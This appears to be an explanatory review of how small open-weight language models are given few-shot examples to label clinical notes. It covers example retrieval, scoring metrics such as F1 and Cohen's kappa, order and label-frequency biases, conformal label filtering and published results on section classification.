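# Few-shot prompting of open language models to label clinical text: accuracy, consistency and evaluation

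## What it means to label a clinical note with a small open model

Clinical text labelling means assigning a value from a fixed list to a note, a passage or a phrase in a patient record. Doctors and nurses write much of the record as free text, and a computer cannot count or filter free text until a person or a program has turned it into such values. Hospitals and researchers now give some of this work to language models, including small ones that run on a hospital's own machines. Take an invented note from a surgical ward:

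> Day 3 after bowel resection. Coughing since last night, denies fever. Creatinine 190, was 80 before surgery. Likely acute kidney injury. Stop ibuprofen, repeat bloods tomorrow.

One labelling task is to assign each passage a section type. Many clinicians write notes in SOAP order: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (what staff measure), assessment and plan. In this note, the cough is subjective, the creatinine (a blood measure of kidney function) is objective, the kidney injury is the assessment, and the last sentence is the plan. The note has no headings, so the labeller must infer the sections from the content.

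Another job is to decide whether a symptom is present, absent or not mentioned. Here cough is present, fever is absent, and chest pain is not mentioned. "Absent" and "not mentioned" are easy to merge but should be kept separate, because the patient denied fever, while the note doesn't show whether he had chest pain. Spiero, Rijk and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of local large language models for extraction of signs and symptoms*, used three such values for nine signs and symptoms in the notes of 2,000 Dutch primary care patients with chest infections. The notes recorded chills as present in 4.6% of patients and absent in 0.3%, and did not mention them in the other 95.1%.

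The last task is to assign the registry category. A registry is a database that collects the same facts about every patient with a given condition or treatment. In a surgical registry, this note would go under "acute kidney injury". The registry might also require a severity grade. On the Clavien-Dindo scale, as described in *Zero-Shot Classification of Postoperative Complications From Real-World Discharge Letters*, grade I is a departure from normal recovery that needs no drug treatment or procedure, and grade V is death. Grade I looks right for this patient on day 3, though we can't tell from the note what happened on day 5. Registries can also have many categories. Asperger, Weller and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Complications*, sorted free-text entries from the German Stroke Registry into 89 categories, and one entry could belong to several.

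### Why records work needs labels, and why experts cannot supply them all

Registries have tick-boxes for common complications, but the boxes miss many that clinicians describe in free text. The stroke registry that Asperger and colleagues studied holds 18,069 patients treated by catheter for a blocked brain artery. For eight complications that had a box, the free text added 1,345 instances to the 6,867 in the boxes. It also held 7,546 instances of complications with no box, most often pneumonia, urinary tract infection and delirium. These counts rely on labels from a language model, GPT-5.4, so they are estimates of what clinicians wrote down, not confirmed diagnoses. *Enhancing privacy-preserving deployable large language models for perioperative complication detection* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that surgical registries lacked 27% of complications and misclassified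 about a tenth of those they held.

Having people read the notes instead takes time and money. *Assessment of an EMR-integrated Onco-Insight hospital-based cancer registry system for data completeness* reports that staff at Tata Memorial Centre in India needed about 29 minutes to extract one cancer case by hand. *The Volume and Cost of Quality Metric Reporting* estimates that staff at one US hospital spent 108,478 hours on 162 quality measures in 2018, and that the 26 measures that required someone to read charts cost about $34,000 each per year.

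A program that labels notes still needs expert labels, at least for testing, and clinicians have little time to produce them. In *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes*, Nagoor, Hederman and colleagues (2026) asked five clinicians to judge from 300 intensive-care notes whether the writer thought the patient was getting better or worse. The work took 15 months. All five gave the same answer on only 32 notes, and their overall agreement was 0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Experts agree more when the question is more precise. In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026) had two doctors mark negated findings in 1,000 radiology reports under written guidelines, and agreement on a similar scale reached 0.957. They still estimated that labeling 4,200 such reports would take 63 to 126 hours.

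A hospital with its own categories will usually have to label its own test notes, because it can rarely reuse someone else's labels. In *Clinical Document Metadata Extraction*, Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 67 articles, published from 2011 to August 2025, on labels that describe a document rather than the patient's disease: its type, its sections, the author's role, the medical specialty and the care setting. Forty-five articles tested a labelling method, five analysed how such labels vary, and 17 used the labels in a further task, such as finding patients with a given disease or working out what an acronym stands for. Only 28 of the 67 used any public dataset. Sections have the most public datasets, but few of these share a list of labels: SOAP has four labels, while MedSecId, a corpus of more than 2,000 intensive-care notes, has 50. Miller and colleagues found three public datasets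 for document type, four for specialty, and none that explicitly labelled care setting or author role.

Privacy is the main reason to run the model in-house. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (Xu, Pythoud and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at Lausanne University Hospital, where the rules did not allow patient data to go to outside services. The team could test only models of up to 24 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training and that must fit in memory when it runs. The server had three older graphics cards with 72 gigabytes of memory in total. The cards could not handle the compact 16-bit format in which developers publish many models, so the team loaded these models at 32 bits, or four bytes, per parameter. At that size a 24-billion-parameter model takes up 96 gigabytes, so the software had to put part of it in ordinary system memory.

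Research data come with similar limits. PhysioNet distributes MIMIC, a widely used collection of de-identified hospital records from Boston. Its *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) states that the user agreement forbids passing the data to third parties, including through an online interface. PhysioNet strongly recommends local models, and it tells researchers who use a cloud service anyway to make sure that the service does not keep the data, train on them or let employees read them.

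A hospital may prefer to run a model locally, but the law does not always require it. A cloud vendor can meet US health-privacy law by signing an agreement with the hospital, as *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* points out, but the hospital then depends on that vendor. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* lists the costs of a local model as processors, secure storage, security monitoring, version control and specialist staff, which may be more than a small hospital can afford.

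### From rules to prompts

According to Miller and colleagues, programs that labelled notes relied heavily on hand-written rules until roughly 2015, such as finding "Plan:" at the start of a line or treating a symptom after "denies" as absent. Anyone can read and correct such rules, but those that depend on headings fail when a note has none, and Weng and colleagues add that early negation rules struggled with unusual grammar. Classifiers, which came next, learn the link between text and label from notes that experts have already labelled. The strongest have been BERT-type models, neural networks that first learn from general or medical text and then train further on the labelled notes. Kayira, Elyazori and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes for Cancer Research and Patient Care*, reviewed 226 studies from 2014 to early 2024, and in 181 of them the system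 learned from hand-labelled text. Most (161) used documents from a single institution, a limitation because classifiers often lose accuracy at other hospitals, where section names and abbreviations differ. Classifiers also need many labelled notes. Spiero and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of their nine symptoms and needed at least 800 labelled notes for adequate results.

A language model can attempt the same job without being trained on the hospital's label list. It is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given some text, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software uses these to pick a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. To label a note, the software gives the model the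 note and a question about it, and the tokens the model adds are the label.

A prompt is the text given to the model. In zero-shot prompting, it contains instructions but no worked examples, such as "Does this patient have a fever? Answer present, absent or not mentioned", followed by the ward note. Few-shot prompting adds some labelled examples before the note, for instance "Temp 39.2 on arrival" labelled present, "Afebrile overnight" labelled absent, and "Here for suture removal" labelled not mentioned. (Some authors, including Spiero and colleagues, call prompting with a single example "one-shot".) The examples affect what the model is likely to produce only while they are in the prompt, and they don't change its parameters, so a hospital can change its label list by editing the prompt.

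In static few-shot prompting, every note gets the same examples. In dynamic few-shot prompting, the software chooses examples for each note, usually by retrieving the most similar labelled passages. In both cases, the examples take up part of the context window, the limited number of tokens a model can read at once. Xu and colleagues required a window of at least 8,000 tokens to fit their hospital's documents, and they ran every test zero-shot (without examples), partly because it is hard to choose good examples in a limited space. They also rejected a biomedical model that lacked instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model answer a request rather than just continue the text.

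How the software picks a token also affects the label. If token *i* has score *z*<sub>i</sub>, its probability is

*p*<sub>i</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>i</sub> / *T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z*<sub>j</sub> / *T*)

where *T* is the temperature. Suppose that the model gives "present" a score of 2, "absent" 1 and "not mentioned" 0, and pretend that each label is one token and that no other token competes. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Software that draws at random from them would pick something other than "present" on one run in three. At 0.5 the probability of "present" rises to 0.87. Greedy decoding skips the draw and always takes the token with the highest score; since nobody can divide by zero, "temperature 0" is in practice a name for the same thing. Xu and colleagues used greedy decoding, and Weng and colleagues set the temperature to 0. Either choice removes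 the random draw, though small differences in software and hardware can still move the scores.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Strictly, an open-source model also comes with its training data and code, which developers often don't release. Medical papers tend to use the two terms interchangeably. Xu and colleagues, for example, call their six models open-source, though their requirement was that the weights be public. Public weights let a hospital label notes on its own computers and keep using one version of the model for years. The missing training data matter when someone tests the model on public notes, because nobody outside the developer can rule out that the model saw those notes in training. "Small" has no agreed limit, but here it means roughly 2 to 30 billion parameters, a size that one or a few local processors can run.

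### How to score the labels

Researchers score a model against reference labels, the labels that experts gave to the same notes. Accuracy, the share of notes with the right label, is the obvious measure and a poor one when a label is rare. Precision and recall look at one label at a time. Say that experts find acute kidney injury in 20 of 100 notes, and that the model puts this label on 16 notes and is right about 12 of them. Precision is the share of the model's positives that are correct, 12/16 or 0.75. Recall is the share of the true cases that the model found, 12/20 or 0.60. The F1 score is their harmonic mean,

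F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which comes to 0.67 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model cannot earn a high F1 by putting the label on everything.

Each label has its own F1 score, and researchers combine these scores in one of two ways. Macro F1 is their plain average, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Micro F1 pools the correct and incorrect decisions for all labels and computes a single score, so common labels affect it most. When every note gets exactly one label, micro F1 over all the labels equals accuracy.

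Micro and macro F1 can differ widely, as the results for chills in the Dutch notes show. A program that always answered "not mentioned" would be right for 95.1% of patients and have a micro F1 of 0.951, but it would never find a patient with chills. Its F1 would be 0.975 for "not mentioned" and zero for the other two labels, so its macro F1 would be 0.325. Spiero and colleagues had a similar result when they tried prompting. For most symptoms, their models gave every note the same label, and macro recall was 0.33, which corresponds to full recall on one label and none on the other two. Macro F1 was 0.08, lower than for the program above, so the label they gave must often have been an uncommon one. These were BERT-type models that the team had joined to a text-generating component, so the failure is weak evidence about small models built to follow instructions.

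Cohen's kappa answers a different question: how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce. The two sets may come from two clinicians, from a clinician and a model, or from two runs of one model. The formula is

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> the agreement to expect if each side kept its own share of each label but handed the labels out at random.

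Suppose a model labels 100 notes twice for the presence of a symptom. Both runs answer yes on 10 notes and no on 80. They differ on the remaining 10, with each run answering yes on five of them. Observed agreement is 90/100, or 0.90. Each run answers yes 15 times and no 85 times, so by chance both would answer yes with probability 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 and no with probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, for a total chance agreement of 0.745. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.155 / 0.255, or about 0.61.

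Kayira and colleagues had a stronger case of this while screening papers for their review. Two of them agreed on 96% of the titles and abstracts, yet kappa was 0.54. They were rejecting nearly everything, so they would have agreed on about 91% by chance, calculated from these two figures. They often disagreed on the papers that at least one of them wanted to keep.

Two runs can agree on a wrong label, so kappa does not measure correctness. It also depends on how common each label is. If the two runs in the worked example had split their answers evenly, agreeing on yes for 45 notes and no for 45 and disagreeing on the same 10, observed agreement would still be 0.90, but chance agreement would drop to 0.50 and kappa would rise to 0.80. Kappas for a rare complication and a common symptom are therefore not directly comparable, and readers need the label counts to interpret either one.

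## How examples are picked for each note

Dynamic few-shot prompting needs an example store, which is a collection of passages that experts have already labelled, and a way to find the stored passages that most resemble a new one. The usual tool for finding them is an embedding model, a small neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers, its embedding. The network has learned to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. The method then has eight steps:

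1. Experts label a set of passages from the hospital's notes.
2. The embedding model turns each passage into an embedding.
3. The software saves every embedding with its passage and label. This is the example store.
4. When a new passage arrives, the same embedding model turns it into an embedding.
5. The software ranks the stored passages by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the new one.
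6. It takes the top *k* passages, where *k* is a number that the team has chosen.
7. It writes those passages and their labels into the prompt, between the instructions and the new passage.
8. The language model continues the prompt, and the software reads the label off the continuation.

The first three steps happen once, or whenever the team adds to the store, and the other five happen for every new passage. The store does not have to be large. In *Improving few-shot named entity recognition for large language models* (Ge, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model picked out medical terms about as well with a store of 100 to 200 labelled texts as with the full training sets.

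Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ<sub>i</sub> *a*<sub>i</sub>*b*<sub>i</sub> / (√Σ<sub>i</sub> *a*<sub>i</sub>² × √Σ<sub>i</sub> *b*<sub>i</sub>²)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. The same arithmetic applies to real embeddings, which have hundreds of numbers.

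### One passage, worked by hand

Take this invented passage, from a clinic letter without headings:

> Lives alone since her husband died. Stopped smoking in 2010. Wine at weekends.

The task is to assign it to social history, past medical history or family history. Suppose the store holds five passages, with these (also invented) similarities to the new one:

| Rank | Stored passage | Label | Similarity |
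|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lives with her daughter. Never smoked. | social history | 0.86 |
| 2 | Smokes ten a day, beer most evenings. | social history | 0.81 |
| 3 | Emphysema. Stopped smoking in 2012. | past medical history | 0.74 |
| 4 | Widowed, retired cook. | social history | 0.70 |
| 5 | Father smoked, died of lung cancer at 60. | family history | 0.66 |

With *k* = 3, the software takes the top three rows and builds this prompt:

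```
Which section of the record does the last passage belong to?
Answer with one of: social history, past medical history,
family history.

Passage: Lives with her daughter. Never smoked.
Section: social history

Passage: Smokes ten a day, beer most evenings.
Section: social history

Passage: Emphysema. Stopped smoking in 2012.
Section: past medical history

Passage: Lives alone since her husband died. Stopped smoking
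in 2010. Wine at weekends.
Section:
```

The prompt stops where the label should go, so the most natural continuation is a label, in this case "social history". The prompt has no example of family history, and that label appears only in the instructions.

The team may instead require one example per label. The software then takes the highest-ranked passage for each label, which means rows 1, 3 and 5, and the examples become:

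```
Passage: Lives with her daughter. Never smoked.
Section: social history

Passage: Emphysema. Stopped smoking in 2012.
Section: past medical history

Passage: Father smoked, died of lung cancer at 60.
Section: family history
```

The example about the father's lung cancer has replaced the one about the smoker with the beer, although rows 2 and 4 are both closer to the new passage. The prompt now shows an example of each label, but fewer of its examples resemble the new passage.

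### How the model reads the examples

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) traced how three open-weight models of 3 to 4 billion parameters (Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B) get from examples to an answer. Their prompts held up to twelve sentences of two kinds, such as complaints and compliments, with an arbitrary label for each kind, such as "foo" or "bar". They copied pieces of the network's internal state between prompts that differed in one detail to see which pieces changed the answer. About twenty attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens, store each sentence's kind at the position of the label that follows it. At the end of the prompt, about ninety other heads compare the new sentence with the stored kinds and copy the matching labels.

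The examples therefore work as a small lookup table, and a wrong entry can make the model's labels worse. In one test with six examples, Gao and Gao replaced a single sentence with one of the other kind but kept its label. The model's preference for the right label over the wrong one shrank by a factor of about 18. In Llama-3.2-3B, a similar swap reduced the preference by a factor of only about 1.3. Swapping in a different sentence of the same kind made almost no difference. An expert who mislabels a passage in the example store creates the same mismatch, and the software will copy it into the prompt for every note that resembles that passage.

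The labels matter too. Wu, Guo and Mi (2026), in *Seeing the Unseen*, used open models of up to about 8 billion parameters to detect advertisements for illegal goods and services. Mistral-7B did worse with 32 unlabeled examples than with no examples.

### What the team has to choose

TF-IDF, a much older method than embeddings, can also measure similarity. It represents a passage by its words and gives rare words more weight. A common version multiplies a word's count in the passage by log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of stored passages and *n* is the number that contain the word. With 1,000 stored passages, the multiplier is 0.69 for a word that appears in 500 of them and 4.6 for a word that appears in 10. The software then compares the lists of weights by cosine similarity, as before. TF-IDF needs no neural network, and anyone can see why it fetched a passage. But it cannot match "SOB"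 with "short of breath", which a good embedding model can.

Both methods have trouble with negation. "Denies fever" and "reports fever" share a word and a topic, so either method may pick one as an example for the other, even though their labels are opposite. The language model may not correct this. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) cites earlier research which found that models often rely on words that an example and the new text share.

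Neither method has a clear lead in the tests so far. Ge and colleagues most often got the best results with TF-IDF. Pantelidis, Randl and Henriksson (2025), in *Efficient Text Classification with Conformal In-Context Learning*, found little difference between the two on four sets of non-medical texts, and Wu and colleagues found embeddings slightly better. The choice of embedding model may matter more. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MMRAG*, compared three embedding models on sentences about drug interactions, with ten examples per prompt for Llama-2-7B. The F1 was 0.97 with Contriever, a general-purpose model, and 0.83 with MedCPT, which specialises in medical text. Zhan and colleagues had also trained the Llama model on the task, so these scores are weak evidence about prompting alone, but they are a reason not to assume that a medical embedding model is better.

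The right number of examples depends on how many labels there are. With two labels and randomly chosen examples, most of the models that Wu and colleagues tested improved up to about 32 examples and then levelled off. With 13 labels, they were still improving at 128. Fewer are needed when the examples are well chosen. *Data-Efficient Biomedical In-Context Learning* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) recommends three to five for biomedical tasks with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Adding more can also make results worse. In tests by Ge and colleagues, Llama 3 did best with ten examples on four of five datasets, and its F1 fell by an average of 1.5 points between ten and twenty.

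Irrelevant examples are one possible cause. Wu and colleagues put an exact copy of the text to be labelled, with its correct label, among up to 127 unrelated examples. Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-small found the copy nearly every time, but Qwen2.5-7B missed it more often as the prompt grew. The same ability to copy is a problem when the store of examples holds earlier notes about the same patient, because testing on such notes will overstate the method's accuracy.

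The passages most similar to the new one also tend to resemble each other. Hospital notes are full of copied and templated sentences, so the top five may be five versions of one sentence, which give the model little more information than one would. Zhan and colleagues skipped down the ranking, taking, say, every second passage. In the worked example this gives rows 1, 3 and 5, the same three as the one-per-label rule, but only because of where the labels happened to fall. Another method sorts the store into clusters beforehand and takes one passage from each of the clusters nearest to the new one. Wang and colleagues used a method that lowers a passage's score if the set already contains a similar one, and found that variety in the initial search mattered more than careful re-ranking afterwards. All these methods risk leaving out the one stored passage that would have made the right label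 clear.

Balancing the examples across labels protects rare labels. In *CICLe*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5, a closed model, to sort the titles of food recall notices into 22 product labels. Prompts with two examples of every label gave a macro F1 of 0.72. When the researchers kept only the ten examples most similar to the title being labelled, the prompt covered 6.6 labels on average and macro F1 fell to 0.66. Most labels were rare, so the labels dropped from the prompt were mostly rare ones.

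Balancing examples across labels works only if the store contains notes with each label. For chills, a store of 200 notes drawn at random from Spiero and colleagues' Dutch patients would hold about nine examples of "present" and, more likely than not, none of "absent". To get "absent" examples, the team would have to search for "no chills" and "denies rigors" and label the notes it finds.

A line that reads "None known" may concern allergies or family illness, and only the line before it shows which. The software can add the neighbouring lines to the prompt, and it should then add them to the stored examples too, so that the examples and the new passage have the same form. If the team also embeds the neighbouring lines, the search may pick examples that match their subject instead of the passage's. Embedding only the passage avoids this, although "None known" on its own gives the search little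 information.

All these additions take up room in the context window. Two 40-token examples for each of the 89 complication categories in the German stroke registry would need 7,120 tokens, most of the 8,000-token window that the Lausanne hospital set as its minimum. Randl and colleagues ran into the same problem with 261 types of food hazard, because GPT-3.5's 4,096-token window left under 16 tokens per type.

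The software can also retrieve labelling guidelines instead of examples. In *Can Frontier LLMs Replace Annotators in Biomedical Text Mining?*, Zhao and Goto (2025) split the guidelines for human labellers, which ran from 5 to 16 pages, into short sections and put only the relevant ones into the prompt. They used closed models and research literature, not patient notes. The idea may suit a hospital with a good labelling manual and few labelled notes.

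### The pull of the frequent and the recent label

A model can favour a label just because the prompt contains many examples of it. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes a test in which a language model graded answers to questions about videos as acceptable or not, after seeing four graded examples. When three of the four were acceptable, it accepted 82% of the answers in each of two datasets, about 27 and 16 points more than with other sets of examples. When only one was acceptable, it accepted 58.0% of the answers in one dataset, against 56.5% for human graders. Because the skew had little effect in that direction, a team that tests only sets of mostly unacceptable examples could miss the problem.

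In dynamic prompting, the mix of labels among the examples changes from note to note and gives the model information about the likely label. Two of the three examples in the worked prompt are social history because the new passage reads like social history, so the model's tendency to favour the frequent label helps. A program could even skip the language model and take a vote among the retrieved labels. The same tendency can mislead the model when the search retrieves the wrong examples. If the store had held three passages about emphysema and smoking, all three might have ranked on top, and both their content and their labels would have pushed the model towards "past medical history".

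A balanced prompt removes this pull, but it doesn't show how common each label is. A few random examples don't show this either. Given three of them in one of Zhao and Goto's tests, GPT-4 found 2.88 links between chemicals and diseases per text, where the experts had marked 2.16. A BERT-type model trained on the labelled texts found 2.27, much closer to the experts' figure, although its macro F1 was lower (0.44 against 0.69).

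The order of the examples also affects accuracy. Zhao and colleagues showed in 2021 that reordering the same examples could move GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points, and Lu and colleagues found in 2022 that a bad order could reduce a model's accuracy to near chance. Newer open models are less sensitive to order, but it still matters. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested open models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and the small closed model GPT-5-nano, using ten sets of examples in ten orders each. Accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points on average when a set was reordered, and 2.3 when the set changed but the order stayed fixed. Larger models were usually less sensitive, but in the Llama 3 family sensitivity rose from 1.8 points for the 1-billion-parameter model to 2.8 for the 8-billion one.

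The effect of example order is largest in short prompts, which dynamic prompting tends to produce. When Wu and colleagues shuffled the examples for Mistral-7B in their two-label task, the standard deviation of F1 was 0.048 with eight examples and 0.006 with 64. With 13 labels, the standard deviation stayed between about 0.013 and 0.018 at every prompt length.

Much of this comes from the last few examples. When Wu and colleagues grouped the examples by label and put the illegal advertisements last, the model flagged many more harmless texts. When they put the harmless ones last, false alarms fell, at some risk of missing real cases. Nine open models showed the same bias towards the latest examples on 69 problems from *SMMILE* (2025), a set of medical questions with images. In each of these problems, at least one example has the same answer as the question. Gao and Gao found about two dozen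 attention heads that push against whichever label came last. Switching them off nearly tripled the model's preference for the right label but left it biased towards the most recent one. The bias that Wu and colleagues measured suggests that these heads do not always prevent the model from favouring the last label.

The worked prompt has this weakness. It lists the most similar passage first, so the example next to the new passage is the least similar of the three, and its label is wrong. Reversing the order would put "social history" last without changing anything else in the prompt. No order is always best, though. Randl and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same twenty food-recall examples in two orders. Macro F1 was 0.53 when the examples ran from most to least similar, and 0.49 when they ran from the most to the least probable label, as estimated by a simple classifier.

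Li and colleagues suggest choosing the order of examples by trial. They tried up to 128 random orders on a development set, a batch of labelled texts kept apart from the final test. For classification, the best of 16 to 32 orders reached over 98% of the accuracy of the best order found with hindsight, and about 250 development texts were enough. The best order did not transfer between two datasets of mathematics problems, the only ones on which they tested this. They did not retrieve examples by similarity, but they first grouped each set of examples by label, with two examples per label, so an "order" in their classification tests is a sequence of labels. A hospital that retrieves a fixed number of examples per label could choose a sequence the same way, using its own notes.

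The length of label names can also affect the result, because some software scores each label by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, which penalises long names. If "plan" is one token with probability 0.5, and "history of present illness" is four tokens with probability 0.8 each, the long label scores 0.8⁴, or 0.41, and ranks below "plan". *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) demonstrates such a bias in Llama 3.1 8B and proposes adjusting each label's probability for its length. With this correction, results also depended less on which examples the prompt contained and in what order.

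### Narrowing the labels first

With dozens of labels, one example per label makes a long prompt, and the most similar few leave labels out. Randl and colleagues proposed a way round this that they call conformal in-context learning, or CICLe. A small classifier first rules out the unlikely labels, and the language model chooses among the rest. It works in this way:

1. Train a simple classifier on labelled texts. Randl and colleagues used logistic regression on TF-IDF weights, which gives every label a probability.
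2. Run it on *N* further labelled texts, the calibration set. For each, record 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A high score means that the classifier did badly.
3. Choose an error rate α. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position (*N* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it *q*.
4. For a new text, keep every label with a probability of at least 1 − *q*.
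5. If one label is left, output it and skip the language model. If none is left, output the most probable label.
6. Otherwise, retrieve the two most similar stored texts for each remaining label, put them in the prompt from the most to the least probable label, and let the language model decide.

With 99 calibration texts and an α of 0.05, the position is 100 × 0.95 = 95. If the 95th score is 0.85, the software keeps labels with a probability of at least 0.15. A passage with probabilities of 0.55 for social history, 0.30 for past medical history, 0.10 for family history and 0.05 for medications keeps the first two labels, so its prompt has four examples instead of eight. Conformal prediction, the statistical method behind steps 2 to 4, guarantees that the kept labels include the correct one at least 95% of the time, provided that the new texts are like the calibration texts. The language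 model cannot recover a label that the classifier has removed, so α also limits its accuracy.

On the food recalls, CICLe outperformed its own classifier in all four tasks. With 22 product labels, it raised macro F1 from 0.52 to 0.69. Showing GPT-3.5 two examples of each of the 22 labels gave 0.72, but the prompt was three and a half times as long. With ten hazard labels, the classifier was confident enough to label 40% of the texts without the language model.

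Pantelidis and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original, repeated the test on Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They used 1,000 test texts from each of four public datasets and gave the classifier between 100 and 5,000 labelled texts. For the 8-billion model, the macro F1 scores, averaged over these training sizes, were:

| Texts | Labels | Classifier alone | Similar examples (TF-IDF) | Similar examples (embeddings) | CICLe |
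|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 4 | 0.808 | 0.823 | 0.841 | 0.850 |
| Wikipedia abstracts | 14 | 0.901 | 0.967 | 0.970 | 0.940 |
| Yahoo questions | 10 | 0.333 | 0.540 | 0.533 | 0.561 |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 27 | 0.139 | 0.253 | 0.252 | 0.277 |

CICLe lost on the Wikipedia abstracts, though Pantelidis and colleagues suspect that Llama had seen those texts in training, which would have raised the scores for plain prompting. The other results depended largely on the number of labelled texts. On the news and Yahoo texts together, CICLe and plain retrieval by embeddings scored about the same with 100 to 400 labelled texts (0.686 and 0.688), but CICLe scored higher with 3,000 to 5,000 (0.722 against 0.687). It also needed 17% to 55% fewer examples per prompt, depending on the dataset.

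None of these texts was clinical, and Pantelidis and colleagues leave open whether the method would work in medicine. Their results suggest that a hospital with fewer than about 500 labelled passages would gain little from it. Rare labels are also a problem, because the 95% guarantee is an average over all texts. For chills, a classifier that kept only "not mentioned" for every Dutch patient would satisfy the guarantee, and the software would skip the language model every time. A separate threshold for each label would prevent this, but at α = 0.05 the software can rule out a label only if at least 19 calibration texts have it. For "absent", which applies to 0.3% of patients, that means labelling more than 6,000 notes. The guarantee also covers only one correct label per text, so registry entries that belong to several categories would need a different version of the method.

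## What similar examples gain, and where they do not

Researchers compare prompts that contain similar examples with prompts that contain none, to measure how much examples help at all, and with prompts that contain the same number of randomly chosen examples, to measure how much similarity adds. A hospital needs the second comparison before it builds a store of examples and a way to search it, because choosing random examples takes almost no effort.

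### Section labels

The most direct test of similar examples on clinical notes is *Dynamic Few-Shot Prompting for Clinical Note Section Classification*, published in 2025 and presented to the American Medical Informatics Association by Kurt Miller of the Mayo Clinic. His team gave seven lightweight open models one section of a note at a time and asked what type of section it was. The sections came from two datasets with different lists of types. The team compared prompts with no examples, with random examples, and with the stored sections whose embeddings were closest to the new section's.

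Similar examples gave the highest F1 for all seven models, in every task and on both datasets. In the main task they raised macro F1 by an average of 39.3% over zero-shot prompting and 21.1% over random examples.

The 39.3% rise in macro F1 over zero-shot prompting could be relative or in percentage points. From a zero-shot score of 0.50, a relative rise would give 0.70, and a rise in points would give 0.89. On either reading, more than half of the improvement came from choosing similar examples rather than random ones. In points, random examples added about 18 and similarity another 21. In relative terms, random examples multiplied the zero-shot score by about 1.15 (1.393 divided by 1.211), and similarity multiplied the result by 1.21.

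The gain appeared in all seven models and under both lists of section types, so a quirk of one model or dataset can't explain it. Its size is less certain, because the gain may vary widely between models and rare section types can change macro F1 a lot.

According to AMIA's outline of the talk, the team also varied the number of examples and the amount of labelled data searched, and tried adding the text around each section to the prompt. The surrounding text improved the results further, which fits the case of "None known", a line that makes sense only with the lines around it. A search also suits section labels because clinicians head the same section "A/P", "A&P" or "A:P:". A written definition can hardly list every variant, but the example store contains whichever ones the hospital's own staff use.

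Open models did much worse in an earlier test without retrieved examples. In August 2024, Zhou and Miller (2024), in *Generalizable clinical note section identification with large language models*, gave each model a whole discharge summary. (This is Timothy Miller, of Boston Children's Hospital.) The model had to find where each section began and ended as well as choose its type from a list of 27. The prompt held a definition and some typical headings for every type, plus two sample sections to show the output format, the same two for every note. The test set was 50 summaries from Boston hospitals, all short enough to fit a 4,096-token window. Zhou and Miller ran each open model five times and each GPT model three times, and averaged the micro F1 scores:

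| Model | F1 | F1 if copied text must match the note exactly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (closed) | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| GPT-3.5 (closed) | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Tulu2, 70 billion parameters | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Llama 2 chat, 70 billion | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Vicuna, 13 billion | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Llama 2 chat, 13 billion | 0.39 | 0.13 |

The last column shows how much of the open models' error came from miscopying text. To mark a section, the model had to copy its first and last words, and the software then looked for those words in the note. The scores in the middle column allow small copying errors. Without that allowance, the larger Llama 2 model fell from 0.46 to 0.03, so its low score is weak evidence of whether it could tell one section from another. Scores varied across repeated runs of the open models with a standard deviation of up to 0.03, which is as large as the gap between the two 13-billion-parameter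 models. All four open models derive from Llama 2, which later models have outperformed. These scores also can't be compared with Kurt Miller's percentages, because his models received sections already separated, and his team averaged F1 over section types.

GPT-4's mistakes suggest why examples help even a model that knows a good deal of medicine. It labelled social history and family history perfectly, and its F1 was above 0.9 on nine of the 27 types. For "admitting physician", its F1 was 0.1. GPT-4 put this label on 19 passages, typically ones that began "Dictated by" and named a doctor, while the experts had used it once and usually left such passages alone. For "unknown", its F1 was zero. The experts tended to put this label on the header of the note, while GPT-4 used it for passages whose content was unclear, as the prompt instructed. Medical knowledge would not have prevented these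 errors, because they concern one team's labelling habits. Retrieving one header labelled "unknown" as an example might have prevented the errors on that label.

Zhou and Miller did not get much better results by training the model on labelled notes. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model reached an F1 of 0.29 after training on 25,000 general questions and answers. Adding 50 labelled progress notes to the training data raised this to 0.36, but with 500 notes it was only 0.30, probably because the model had overfitted to the section types of progress notes. *MedSlice* (2025) later reported more success with training, using a curated dataset and a shorter list of sections.

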